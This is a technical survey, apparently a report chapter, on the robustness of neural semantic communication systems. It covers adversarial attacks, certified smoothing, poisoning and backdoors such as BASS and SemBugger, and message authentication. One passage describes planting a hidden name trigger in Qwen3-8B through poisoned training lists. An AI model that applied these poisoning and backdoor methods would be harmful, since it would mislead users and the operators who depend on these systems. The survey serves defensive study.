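DeepJSCC is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (2025) shows that gradients can vanish in an autoencoder's compressed layers, which hides weaknesses. Its attack uses the loss to scale gradients from earlier layers, so it keeps making progress when gradients from later layers vanish. On one autoencoder, it distorted the output 14% to 16% more than the best older attack. Defences removed much of the older attacks' effect, but the new attack remained comparatively effective.

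### Checks a reader can apply

Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs that readers can look for in published results. Together with the later work, they suggest these checks:

- **More steps.** The tester should add steps until accuracy stops falling. A one-step attack should not do more harm than a many-step attack with the same budget.
- **Several starting points.** A search that stalls from one random start may succeed from another. Tramèr and colleagues say that repeating an attack can often lower accuracy by 10% or more.
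- **Larger budgets.** Accuracy should keep falling as the budget grows and eventually reach zero. If it levels off above zero, the attack has failed.
- **Attacks that do not need the target's gradient.** These include transfer attacks, random search and methods that use only the system's output scores. If any of them beats the white-box attack, the white-box attack was too weak.

Transfer attacks are a weak test of a defence unless the attacker computes them on a nearly identical model. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time.

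When an attack is run from several starting points over a noisy channel, counting any error as a success exaggerates the damage. A system that misreads an unaltered picture in 5% of transmissions has a 64% chance of at least one error in 20 tries. It is better to choose one crafted picture and measure accuracy on it over new draws of the noise.

### How the published encoder defences fare

The codebook system of Hu and colleagues passes two of these checks. The attack computed for its own weights did more harm than attacks computed for other networks, and accuracy fell as the attack budget grew. But the first check was easy to pass because the other networks had different architectures and no codebook. A harder test would be to compute the attack on a copy of the system with the lookup removed.

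The main attack used only five steps, which is few for a system whose gradients are approximate. Hu and colleagues describe no restarts or gradient-free attacks. Their system also discards patches partly at random, so an attacker should average the gradient over many random selections. These omissions affect the comparisons with other systems as well as the system's own score. Five steps may be nearly enough against the continuous systems but not against the codebook, in which case part of the codebook's measured advantage comes from the weakness of the attack.

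*SignDeepSC* shows a clearer warning sign. The system shuffles the features in an order derived from its semantic signature, using an operation with no gradient. The paper acknowledges that this may raise concerns about gradient masking. Its BLEU-4 scores under attack, with a budget of 0.7 over a fading channel, were:

| Version | One-step FGSM | Ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| With shuffling | 0.375 | 0.537 |
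| Without shuffling | 0.250 | 0.226 |

With shuffling, the ten-step attack did less harm than the one-step attack, FGSM. Step size could explain part of this. In the ten-step attack, each value started at a random point between −0.7 and 0.7 and could move by at most 0.7 in total, so many values never reached the most harmful end of the range. FGSM moved every value by the full 0.7. But without shuffling, the same ten-step attack was slightly stronger than FGSM, so shuffling probably sent its steps in the wrong direction.

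The attacker in this test could not include the shuffling in the gradient. An attacker who averaged over many possible orders might do better. In its main results, the paper also reports only 0.237 for the system under what appears to be the same ten-step attack, and it doesn't explain the difference from 0.537.

In another test, the attacker also altered the signature by up to 0.1. Ten steps of PGD cut the score from 0.238 to 0.050, while FGSM had no harmful effect. Testing with FGSM alone would have made the signature look safe.

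The evidence for noise-trained decoders has a different gap, because both attacks that Zhang, Shao and colleagues ran on DeepJSCC follow the decoder's gradient. If a misleading gradient weakens one attack, it may well weaken the other.

Hidden gradients are less of a concern in Slim and colleagues' work, because DeepSC has no lookup or rounding between the attacked layers and the output. However, they tested no transfer attacks, and their attacks used few steps, each too large. In the diagnostic tests, PGD always started from zero change. Over the fading channel, the simulation drew new channel conditions at each step of the attack, so successive gradients may have pointed in different directions. A weaker search could therefore explain part of the smaller damage under fading.

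The most thorough of these tests is the energy study by Fallahreyhani and colleagues. Their attack used 20 steps and accounted for randomness, and they checked the results with restarts and more steps. Their receiver cleans each picture with a diffusion model, a network that removes disturbances in up to 20 passes. A controller decides how many passes to run. The system classified 60% of CIFAR-100 pictures correctly under attacks of 12/255 and 52% under the strongest radio attack.

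The attacker knew how many passes the controller had chosen but did not try to influence that choice. An attacker might do better with a disturbance that looks harmless enough for the controller to skip the cleaning and save energy. The team presents its results as measurements rather than guarantees.

### A guarantee from random noise

Failed attacks can't prove that no better attack exists. Certified robustness instead proves that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. The Lipschitz limits described earlier are one way to get such a proof. Randomized smoothing is another, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that it works with any classifier without modification.

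Instead of classifying a picture once, the system adds random noise to many copies, classifies each, and gives the most common answer. Let the noise have standard deviation σ in every value, and let *p*_A and *p*_B be the probabilities of the most common answer and the runner-up. An attacker then shifts the picture by a length *r*. By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most vulnerable classifier with these probabilities has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Only the noise in that direction matters, so the shift changes the two probabilities to, at worst,

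Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − *r*/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_B) + *r*/σ).

Here Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *t*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The answer stays the same as long as the first probability is larger than the second, which holds for every shift shorter than

*R* = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)).

*Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (2024) gives the same formula. With σ = 0.25, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so

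*R* = 0.125 × 2.56 ≈ 0.32.

This radius is an ℓ2 length, so in a large picture it allows very little change to each value. If an attacker alters all 150,528 values of the roadside camera's picture equally, a radius of 0.32 allows each to change by about a fifth of a brightness step. In a 32-by-32 picture, it allows about 1.5 steps, compared with the four in Hu and colleagues' main test. Covering four steps in the large picture would take a radius of 6.2. Even if *p*_A were 0.999, that would require noise with a standard deviation of 2, twice the full range from black to white.

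The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. A camera that always sends "clear" would have an unlimited radius. Studies should therefore report certified accuracy, the share of pictures with both a correct answer and a large enough radius.

### What repeated sampling costs

The system can't know *p*_A exactly and has to estimate it from samples. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies give the same answer, the estimate is 0.9, but a lower limit with 99.9% confidence is about 0.87, which reduces the radius from 0.32 to about 0.28. Even when every copy agrees, the number of samples limits the radius. For two classes, σ = 0.25 and the same confidence, the largest possible radii are:

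| Noisy copies | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 |

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed for prediction and certification the main weakness of randomized smoothing. A camera that processed 30 pictures a second, using 1,000 noisy copies of each, would run its encoder 30,000 times a second. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes substitutes that need less computation and have "marginal guarantees", which normally means that the guarantees hold on average over inputs rather than for each one. That may not be enough for a vehicle that has to detect a particular pedestrian.

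### What a certificate would cover in a semantic link

The certificate covers changes made at the point where the system adds the noise, so the camera has to add noise to the picture to protect against crafted pictures. Sending the message for each of 1,000 noisy copies would take 16,000 numbers instead of 16. The camera could instead run its own copy of the decoder, take the vote and send only the answer, but the certificate would not cover changes made after the vote.

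Protecting the received signal looks more practical. The vehicle can make many noisy copies of the 16 numbers it receives and run only the decoder on each. If the signal has an average power of 1 per number, an attack with a tenth of its power has a length of √1.6 ≈ 1.26. With σ = 0.5, the vehicle could certify its decision against this attack if about 99.4% of the noisy copies gave the same answer, before allowing for sampling error. This seems achievable for an easy decision, though the added noise has a quarter of the signal's power. This defence would not stop the printed coat, because the message would already be wrong when it was sent.

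The channel's noise cannot replace the vote, because each message passes through it only once, but it gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose the decoder is right 90% of the time at an SNR of 9 dB, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.355 per number. If an attacker adds a disturbance of length 0.32, then by the first expression above, the decoder will still be right at least 65% of the time. This holds only if the attacker chooses the disturbance without knowing the noise. The attacker in Zhang, Shao and colleagues' experiments sees the received signal first, so the guarantee would not apply.

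Such certificates also don't cover rewording, tampering with the training data or replacing a message entirely. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure.

No one appears to have certified a semantic encoder as of December 2026. The nearest wireless example is *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (2024), which applies the method to classifiers that identify how a radio signal is modulated. These classifiers make a single decision about a received signal and have no learned message to protect. In their survey, Zhang, Liang and colleagues list certification of deployed systems among the field's open problems.

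## Can a hardened encoder withstand poisoned training data?

Adversarial training, codebooks and certificates all assume that the training data are correct. An attacker who can change the data doesn't have to search for a harmful disturbance, because the model learns during training to send the wrong message. Zhang, Liang and colleagues point out that encryption and error control do not reveal this attack, just as they do not reveal crafted inputs.

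### How a few examples can change what a message means

Training lowers the average loss over all examples, so every mislabelled example pulls the weights towards its wrong label. Suppose the roadside camera's training set contains 10,000 pictures of people, and an attacker relabels 100 of them "empty road". If nothing distinguishes these 100 from the rest, the cross-entropy is lowest when the system gives pictures of people a 99% probability of showing a person, and the vehicle still brakes. The attacker would have to relabel about half the pictures to make "empty road" the more likely answer.

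A trigger makes the attack much easier. If the same 100 pictures also contain a yellow sticker that appears nowhere else, the system can fit every example by outputting "empty road" when the sticker is present and "person" when it isn't. The loss is then close to zero on both groups, and accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changes.

Guo and colleagues distinguish such wrong-label poisoning from clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker alters the inputs but leaves the labels correct. Checking the labels doesn't reveal a clean-label attack, but the attack is harder to make work. If the sticker appears only in pictures of empty roads labelled "empty road", the model can get the answer from the road and ignore the sticker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Homeopathic Learning* that earlier researchers overcame this by weakening the natural features of the poisoned pictures.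 Either kind of poisoning can plant a backdoor. In shared training, an attacker can also send a harmful update to the common model without showing anyone the data behind it.

### Why hardening against crafted inputs need not help

The attacks used in adversarial training raise the loss, which depends on the label. If a picture of a person with a sticker is labelled "empty road", PGD searches for changes that would make the system detect the person, and training then teaches the system to ignore those changes. The hardened camera would report an empty road for the poisoned picture and for slightly altered versions of it.

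Hardening can also make the model rely more on a bold trigger. In the linear example, a feature was worth weighting only if it added more to the margin than the attacker could take away. A sticker that changes pixel values by 0.5 easily passes this test at ε = 0.016, while many natural cues fail it. A trigger fainter than ε should fail too, because the attacks used in training can erase it.

Experiments on image classifiers fit both predictions. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reports that increasing the ℓ∞ training budget, up to 12/255, made backdoors more successful. But adversarial training easily weakened WaNet, a backdoor triggered by slightly warping the image. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarizes several such studies, saying that models hardened against certain attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors. Nobody appears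 to have repeated these tests on a semantic encoder.

Limiting the encoder's Lipschitz constant leaves a similar gap. A sticker of 20 by 20 pixels covers 1,200 colour values, and changing each by 0.5 changes the picture by an ℓ2 distance of about 17. The distant pedestrian in the earlier example changed it by only 9.8, so an encoder smooth enough to ignore every change as large as the sticker would also miss the pedestrian.

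### From a white square to four hidden targets

The first backdoors in semantic communication made a classifier give the wrong answer. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Semantic-Symbol Reconstruction in Semantic Communications* (Zhou, Hu and Qian, 2024) extended the attack to systems that reconstruct images. The attack, BASS, adds a small square to some of the sender's training images and replaces the matching images at the receiver with a handwritten 5. After training, the receiver reconstructs any image with the square as a 5.

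The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, averaged over SNRs. "Clean" is the PSNR of ordinary pictures, and "target" measures how closely the output for a triggered picture matches the attacker's 5. The ratios 1/8 and 1/4 are the message's length relative to the picture's.

| Training pictures poisoned | Clean, 1/8 | Target, 1/8 | Clean, 1/4 | Target, 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.9 dB | 13.8 dB | 27.0 dB | 9.5 dB |
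| 10% | 25.7 dB | 30.0 dB | 26.6 dB | 30.7 dB |
| 20% | 24.3 dB | 31.0 dB | 25.2 dB | 33.5 dB |
| 40% | 23.3 dB | 33.1 dB | 24.6 dB | 33.9 dB |

Poisoning 1% of the pictures failed, but poisoning 10% produced a good copy of the 5 and lowered clean quality by at most half a decibel compared with the 1% case. On MNIST, poisoning 1% was enough, with target scores of about 30 dB. The difference may arise because a system trained on handwritten digits already has to reproduce 5s.

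BASS has only one target. *Toward Polymorphic Backdoor against Semantic Communication via Intensity-Based Poisoning* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) presents SemBugger, a backdoor with several. A neural network produces a faint pattern for each picture, and the attacker selects the output by changing how strongly the pattern is added. In the main tests, four strengths led to four different pictures. Training combined four aims: producing the right target at each strength, preserving ordinary pictures, keeping the pattern faint, and separating the messages of triggered pictures from those of clean ones.

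In tests on five image systems and four datasets, with 20% of the training images poisoned, the SemBugger attack succeeded more than 99.9% of the time at an SNR of 25 dB and between 94% and 98% of the time at 5 dB. With only 5% poisoned, success fell to about 50% at 25 dB and 30% at 5 dB.

At 25 dB, the backdoor lowered the PSNR of clean pictures by 0.5 to 2.2 dB. The average loss in the paper's results is about 1.4 dB, or 37% more squared error. An engineer would notice this by comparing the system with a clean version, but a customer who buys only the poisoned version can't make that comparison. Checking the accuracy of a later task would reveal even less, because when the team added a digit classifier to the receiver, the backdoor lowered its accuracy on clean pictures by less than one percentage point, even at 5 dB.

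For these success rates, an attack counts as successful if the output's similarity to a target exceeds a threshold. The paper sets this threshold at the average similarity for normal outputs minus three standard deviations. Almost every normal output would exceed that, but the paper reports a success rate of zero for clean systems, so the threshold is probably the average plus three standard deviations. Even then, an output can count as a success by being unusually similar to the target without being a close copy.

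SemBugger also assumes that the attacker chooses both the training examples and the loss. In its scenarios, the customer obtains the system from an outside training service, or someone modifies it after training. The results are therefore most relevant to engineers who use other people's models. They don't show how well the attack would work if the attacker could only add pictures to a training set.

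### Does a codebook or narrow bottleneck keep the trigger out?

One of the five systems, JSCC-q, uses a learned codebook, but SemBugger still succeeded against it at least 99.93% of the time at 25 dB. At 5 dB, it succeeded 94% to 98% of the time, about as often as against the other systems. Rounding to the nearest code vector removes small accidental shifts, but training on poisoned pictures makes the encoder turn a faint pattern into a large shift, so the codebook transmits the attacker's message as reliably as any other.

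A narrower bottleneck helped a little. In a system called JSCC-f, attacks succeeded at least 99.76% of the time when the message was a quarter as long as the picture, and 88% to 93% of the time when it was a twelfth as long. The backdoor also reduced quality on clean pictures more with the shorter message, by up to 2.4 dB, compared with at most 1.1 dB when the message was two-fifths as long as the picture. Zhou and colleagues likewise found BASS more effective with longer messages.

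Limiting the size of the message is unlikely to stop a backdoor, because a backdoor needs very little capacity. Choosing between four targets and normal operation takes only log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, while a CIFAR-10 picture compressed to a twelfth of its original length still takes 256 numbers. Even a one-bit message can carry a false "clear". The information bottleneck objective wouldn't remove the trigger either, because a sticker that predicts the label in the training data counts as useful information.

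Masking, the other part of Hu and colleagues' codebook system, may not help much. When Yang and colleagues kept only half of SemBugger's pattern on MNIST pictures, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time, and with a sixteenth it succeeded 91.1%. Nobody appears to have tested a masked codebook against a backdoor, or compared the same encoder with and without a codebook. Existing results show that a codebook can carry a trigger, but not whether a smaller or better-designed one would make the backdoor harder to plant.

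### Triggers in the radio signal

A trigger can enter through the channel without passing through the encoder. *Wireless Backdoor Attack and Defense for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) studies two senders that transmit CIFAR-10 pictures at the same time on the same channel. The receiver gets the sum of both signals and uses separate decoders to rebuild and classify each sender's picture. During some training steps, the attacker adds a fixed, low-power waveform to this sum and changes the second sender's label to a chosen class. When the waveform appears again after training, the receiver assigns the second sender's pictures to that class.

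The attack worked over a wide range of trigger powers and poisoning rates. The first sender's pictures received the attacker's label only about 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance with ten classes. Without the trigger, average accuracy fell by 0.07% and picture quality by 0.12 dB, so ordinary tests would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

The attack's success rate fell to chance if the waveform arrived earlier or later than it had in training. The attacker can overcome this by varying the arrival time during training. With a trigger at a tenth of the signal's power and 10% of training steps poisoned, varying the arrival time over 5 positions preserved 94.6% of the success rate achieved with exact timing, and 10 positions preserved 91.5%. But an attacker outside the system can only supply the waveform. Changing the label requires access to the training process, which is much harder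 to get than a radio to send the waveform.

*A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction* (2025) describes a backdoor triggered by a property of the channel, such as its type of fading or its noise level, rather than by a waveform. The backdoor can therefore activate without any action by the attacker, and a defender who inspected only the images would find no trigger. The paper reports near-perfect success for the attack on four image systems.

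Sagduyu and colleagues' defence adds trigger waveforms to the received signal during training but keeps the correct labels. Training alternates between clean, poisoned and defensive steps. The attack's success rate fell close to chance at every power and poisoning rate tested. On clean pictures, accuracy was 0.32% higher and picture quality 1.01 dB higher than in the system without an attack, perhaps because the extra disturbances helped the decoder generalize. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) warns that a related method, which creates poisoned examples during training, can slow training down.

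The defender has to know that the trigger is a waveform added to the signal. The paper says that the defender doesn't need the exact waveform and generates others independently, but it uses the same symbol for the attacker's waveform and the defender's. Whether they are the same matters because each waveform consists of 200 real numbers, and two random waveforms of that length are almost perpendicular, so a decoder that learns to ignore one may not ignore the other. A test with waveforms of known similarity would show how far the protection extends.

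### Poisoned updates in shared training

When many devices train one encoder or decoder, each usually computes an update from its own data, and a central server averages the updates. Suppose nine cameras each send an update that raises a weight by 0.1, and a malicious tenth sends −5. The average is −0.41, so one device has reversed the change. The median is still 0.1, as is the trimmed average, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging.

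*A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* lists such robust aggregation among the promising defences for semantic communication. The method assumes that most devices are honest and send similar updates. If seven cameras on lit roads send an update of 0.1 and three on unlit roads send 0.5, the median is again 0.1, whereas the average would be 0.22. The model then learns less from the unlit roads, so even without an attack it performs worse for honest devices with unusual data. Trimming also won't remove the effect of an attacker who sends 0.12 in every round, because that value is within the normal range.

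*Trustworthy Semantic Communication for Vehicular Networks* (2025) proposes testing the updates instead. A server applies each vehicle's update and measures how well the resulting model preserves the meaning of a set of evaluation examples. It then drops the bad updates and gives more weight to the best of the rest. The method assumes that the server is honest and that the evaluation examples represent all the vehicles. It should catch updates that damage the model generally, but a backdoor that lowers accuracy by 0.07% would probably pass, because the evaluation examples don't contain its trigger.

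A fixed test also lets attackers prepare for it. Peng, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Based Data Poisoning Attacks Defense*, treat the problem as a game between attacker and defender. In their system, DPAD-MUSC, many devices build a shared decoder without revealing their data, and malicious ones send updates computed from poisoned pictures. The defence has three parts:

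1. Reinforcement learning, which improves a strategy by trial and error, finds the attack that lowers accuracy most while escaping detection.
2. A generative network produces poisoned pictures that follow this strategy.
3. A detector trains on these pictures and then excludes similar ones from the decoder's training.

Over a channel with random noise, the detector led to higher accuracy than five earlier methods on three image datasets. The comparison supports training a detector against attackers who adapt, but only for the attacks included in the game. The simulated attacker tries to lower accuracy, so the detector's success against it is weaker evidence that it would detect backdoors, which leave accuracy almost unchanged. The method also requires more computation. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks via Similarity in Semantic Communication Systems*, consider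 it too demanding for real-time systems, though much of the computation happens during training.

### Finding poisoned examples

Wei and colleagues filter the data before training. They assume that the engineers have a trusted set of clean examples and an encoder trained only on clean data. The encoder converts each new picture to a message *v*, and the filter measures its distance from the average clean message *μ*:

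*S* = √((*v* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*v* − *μ*)).

The matrix *Σ* describes how clean messages vary, so a shift raises *S* more in a direction where they vary little. The filter discards a picture if *S* exceeds a threshold.

The team used 10,000 trusted MNIST pictures and poisoned others by adding a watermark to 4s and labelling them 1. With the threshold set at the largest distance of any trusted picture, the filter missed about a fifth of the poisoned pictures. With the threshold lowered so that 98% of the trusted pictures fell below it, the filter caught every poisoned picture. It was correct in 99.06% of its decisions, and its only errors were clean pictures that it discarded.

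The share of clean pictures lost looks small, but these are the ones that differ most from the average. For the camera, they might show a person in a wheelchair or a child behind a parked car. The study measured only detection, so it doesn't show how well a system trained on the remaining pictures would work. A visible watermark on digits is also an easy test. SemBugger's trigger is much fainter and may not move a clean encoder's message far enough to cross the threshold.

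BASS gives many training examples the same target, so a defender can also filter the data by looking for near-duplicates among the decoder's target pictures. Later in 2024, the same team weakened this defence in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks on Semantic Symbols in Semantic Communications* by adding slightly different noise to each copy of the target, which makes the copies harder to match. Because the noise averages zero, a single training step from the same weights still moves them, on average, in the same direction as it would without the noise.

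Zhou and colleagues also propose keeping the sender's and receiver's training data in one place so that an attacker could not poison them separately. The receiver runs part of the decoder and returns the intermediate values to the sender, which completes the calculation and computes the loss. If the system is meant to reproduce its input, the sender could use that input as the target, leaving no second copy for someone to alter. The arrangement assumes a trustworthy sender and an error-free return link during training. The paper reports no test of it or its effect on clean quality.

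### Removing a backdoor after training

If the data are no longer available, a defender can try to reconstruct the trigger from the model. For BASS, Zhou and colleagues exploit the fact that triggered pictures produce similar messages whatever they show. Their method looks for a pattern Δ and a mask *m*, with values from 0 to 1 that set how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. In corrected form, the search is

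min over *m*, Δ of Σ ‖*f*((1 − *m*)*x*ₖ + *m*Δ) − *f*((1 − *m*)*x*ⱼ + *m*Δ)‖² + λ‖*m*‖,

where the sum covers pairs of different pictures. The first term favours patterns that make all messages alike, and the second favours small patterns. The published formula reverses the role of the mask, so its best solution would be to replace the whole picture.

On MNIST, the recovered pattern activated the backdoor. The search doesn't reduce quality on clean pictures because it doesn't change the model, but engineers still have to remove the backdoor. The method assumes one small trigger that works on every picture. SemBugger violates this assumption because its pattern covers the whole picture, varies between pictures and leads to several targets.

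Pruning removes parts of the network instead. Zhou and colleagues expect the parts responsible for the backdoor to respond strongly to poisoned pictures and weakly to clean ones. They rank the encoder's filters by median response and remove the lowest first. The median mostly reflects clean pictures as long as fewer than half are poisoned. The messages of suspected poisoned pictures change sharply at first, and Zhou and colleagues stop pruning when these messages begin to settle.

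Pruning removed the backdoor in tests on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the MNIST system still reconstructed poisoned pictures badly. Their quality, measured against the originals, recovered to 67.8% on MNIST and almost 100% on CIFAR-10. Pruning lowered clean performance by 2.2% on MNIST and 2.1% on CIFAR-10. These appear to be percentages of PSNR, a logarithmic scale, so they understate the damage. If full quality is 27 dB, a 2.2% loss is about 0.6 dB, but a recovery to 67.8% gives only 18 dB, with roughly seven times the squared error of full quality.

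Yang and colleagues leave the weights unchanged and add random noise to every picture before encoding, a form of the randomized smoothing described earlier. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 per pixel value, SemBugger's success rate fell below 1% in every test. The quality of clean pictures dropped by at most 0.49 dB, and digit classification accuracy by at most 0.22 percentage points.

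The loss seems too small for this much noise. On its own, the noise reduces a picture's PSNR to about 12 dB, yet one defended system reportedly rebuilt MNIST pictures at 36 dB. Averaging the outputs for a thousand or more noisy copies might achieve that, but the reported running time is only 1 to 2 milliseconds per picture, and the paper describes no processing beyond adding noise. An attacker who controls training could also add the same noise to the poisoned examples, which might teach the system to recognize the trigger despite the noise.

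The defence also has a formal guarantee, which makes it the closest that semantic communication has come to a certified system. The guarantee covers triggers up to a length of *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*), where *p* is the probability that a clean picture with noise added produces an output that is not close to any of the attacker's targets. For *p* = 0.99, *R* is about 0.58, which allows a change of fewer than three brightness steps in each value of a CIFAR-10 picture. The defender would have to know the targets to estimate *p*. Like the earlier certificates, the guarantee doesn't ensure a correct output.

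### When clean data activate the poison

Filters usually judge examples or contributors one at a time. In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues showed that poisoned data can seem harmless alone but become harmful when mixed with clean data. They told a copy of a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. After the team added 100,000 lists written for other users without the instruction, the trained copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the name Michael and never for other names. Another small language model behaved similarly.

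The explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine the task with the trigger, so the model can't tell which of the two goes with German. Clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. In the team's simplified regression model, the strength of the learned behaviour is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*_c)),

where *n*ₚ and *n*_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely their tasks match. The constants *a* and *c* represent the pull of the original model. With the team's illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give *L* ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to 0.76.

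An experiment with an image classifier is closer to semantic communication. The team added a white patch to 500 MNIST digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. The classifier misclassified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7, although the poisoned data contained none of these digits. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%. Patched digits from 0 to 4 were almost always classified as 7 with or without the clean data, so in this case the clean data spread an existing backdoor to other digits.

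Nobody appears to have looked for this effect in a semantic encoder. It could arise in shared training, where one contributor's poisoned examples can be mixed with many clean examples of the same task from others. A server that tested each contributor's data separately could miss the danger, so it would also need to test models trained on the mixture. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify the data's source, such as templates or tags, before mixing, but they have not tested this.

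## What if the message is altered after encoding or sent by a dishonest agent?

Hardening an encoder limits what a crafted picture can make it send, but it does not stop an attacker who replaces the message after encoding or controls the camera. Either attacker can send the 16 numbers the encoder gives for an old picture of an empty road. A filter that accepts every message from an honest sender must accept those numbers too.

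How hard it is to replace the whole message depends on the attacker's position. A compromised relay can discard the genuine message and forward another. An attacker with only a transmitter has to cancel the genuine message as well as add the false one. If the two messages are unrelated and have equal average power, their difference has twice that power, so the attacker's signal would have to reach the vehicle with twice the power of the camera's. The attacker would also have to know the genuine message in advance. By comparison, several of the crafted radio signals described earlier needed only about a tenth of the sender's power. Full replacement is therefore mainly a threat from relays, base stations and the sending device itself.

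### Rewriting a message in transit

An old picture may show the wrong weather or traffic, which a vehicle could notice by comparing successive pictures. An attacker can avoid this problem by editing the genuine message instead. Xi and Zhu (2025) describe two ways to do this in *Rethinking Security in Semantic Communication*. They assume the attacker can read and rewrite everything that passes between sender and receiver. They also assume the attacker has the decoder, because they expect manufacturers to standardize it, just as error-correcting codes are standardized today.

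The first method uses a diffusion model. It adds noise to the intercepted message, then removes the noise step by step while steering towards a text description such as "a photo of a tiger". The second method needs no generative model. The attacker decodes the message *z*, measures how well the picture matches the description, and follows the gradient:

*z* ← *z* − η∇(1 − cos(*e*ₓ, *e*ₜ)).

Here η is the step size. The vectors *e*ₓ and *e*ₜ represent the decoded picture and the description. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, produces both. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way. The method resembles PGD, but it is directed toward a chosen result and has no perturbation budget.

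Xi and Zhu tested four image tokenizers over an error-free link. In their published examples, the diffusion method produced convincing tigers, ships and green apples. The gradient method produced dog-like or tiger-like pictures with all four tokenizers. Xi and Zhu report no success rates, so it is unclear how often the attacks work.

Xi and Zhu also claim that the altered messages keep the statistics of genuine ones, but they report no test of this. The claim is plausible for the diffusion model, which has learned what genuine messages look like, but less so for the gradient method, whose loss measures only how well a message matches the description. The gradient method also produces continuous vectors, while a codebook link carries indices. They don't explain how the attacker converts the vectors to indices, and rounding to the nearest code vectors could undo part of the change. Still, a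 filter that looks for unnatural messages wouldn't stop an attacker from encoding a real picture of a tiger.

### What authentication can check

Digital links have a good defence against altered messages. The sender and receiver share a secret key, and the sender attaches a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag computed from the key and every bit of the message. The receiver recomputes the tag and discards the message if the tags differ. An attacker without the key can change an index but can't produce the matching tag. Including a counter or the time when computing the tag prevents the attacker from replaying an old message. A 256-bit tag would triple the length of the camera's 128-bit message but lengthen the 784-bit codebook message of Hu and colleagues by only a third.

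This doesn't work for DeepJSCC's continuous symbols. Modern authentication assumes that the receiver recovers the data perfectly, as Bergström, Gündüz and Günlü (2025) point out in *Multi-hop Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with Deep Hash Distillation*. If the vehicle rounds each received number to 8 bits over a range from −4 to 4, each step is 0.031 wide, while noise at 9 dB has a standard deviation of 0.355, or about 11 steps. Almost every number would round to a different value from the one the camera sent, so the tag would never match.

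The alternative is a check that tolerates small differences. Bergström and colleagues use a neural network that gives similar pictures similar 64-bit "deep hashes", and they train DeepJSCC to preserve these hashes. A sender could authenticate the hash digitally, and the receiver could accept any rebuilt picture whose hash differs from the authenticated one in at most 10 bits. A random hash would pass about once in 100 million tries.

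However, the team measured image quality and hash similarity but not resistance to forgery, and they note that deep hashes are not cryptographic hashes. With a cryptographic hash, it is infeasible to find a second input that gives the same result. A deep hash is designed to give similar pictures similar results, and two pictures of a road can be very similar even if only one contains a distant pedestrian. Because the hash comes from a neural network, an attacker could also use the network's gradient to construct a false picture that passes the hash check.

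Any check that tolerates noise also tolerates tampering of about the same size. Even if the vehicle had a perfect copy to compare with the 16 received numbers, it would have to allow for noise. If it rejected a message only when the total difference was larger than 99% of those caused by noise at 9 dB, an attack that moved every number by 0.3 would still pass about 70% of the time. This may be acceptable, since DeepSC lost little under such an attack on its transmitted numbers. A tolerant check could reject large changes while training with noise dealt with small ones, but nobody appears to have tested the two together.

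Neither kind of check can detect a dishonest or deceived camera. The operator can use a valid tag to trace a false message to that camera and revoke its key, but only after someone discovers the error.

### Repairing a message with a protected summary

*SignDeepSC* tries to repair an altered message instead of rejecting it. The system works as follows:

1. The sender summarizes the encoder's output for the whole sentence in one vector of 128 numbers, the semantic signature.
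2. It compresses the signature to 16 numbers and sends them over a separate link. A 30-token sentence takes 480 numbers, so this adds 3.3%.
3. The receiver expands the signature and splits it into eight parts.
4. In every decoder layer, each word position compares its features *X* with the eight parts and computes a correction *A*. The layer then combines them as (1 − *g*)*X* + *gA*, where the network learns the proportion *g*.

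The split is necessary because attention divides weight among several items, and a single item would always get a weight of 1, whatever the word. To make the decoder use the signature, the designers replaced the main message with random noise in 70% of cases early in training and 10% later. They kept the original sender's weights fixed.

They compared the system with adversarial training and with SemRECT, which uses a generative network to search for a clean version of each damaged sentence. The table gives BLEU-4 scores at 12 dB over a channel with random noise, with attacks that could change each transmitted number by up to 0.7:

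| System | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSC | 0.739 | 0.070 | 0.033 |
| Adversarial training | 0.659 | 0.184 | 0.093 |
| SemRECT | 0.764 | 0.200 | 0.145 |
| SignDeepSC | 0.833 | 0.278 | 0.278 |

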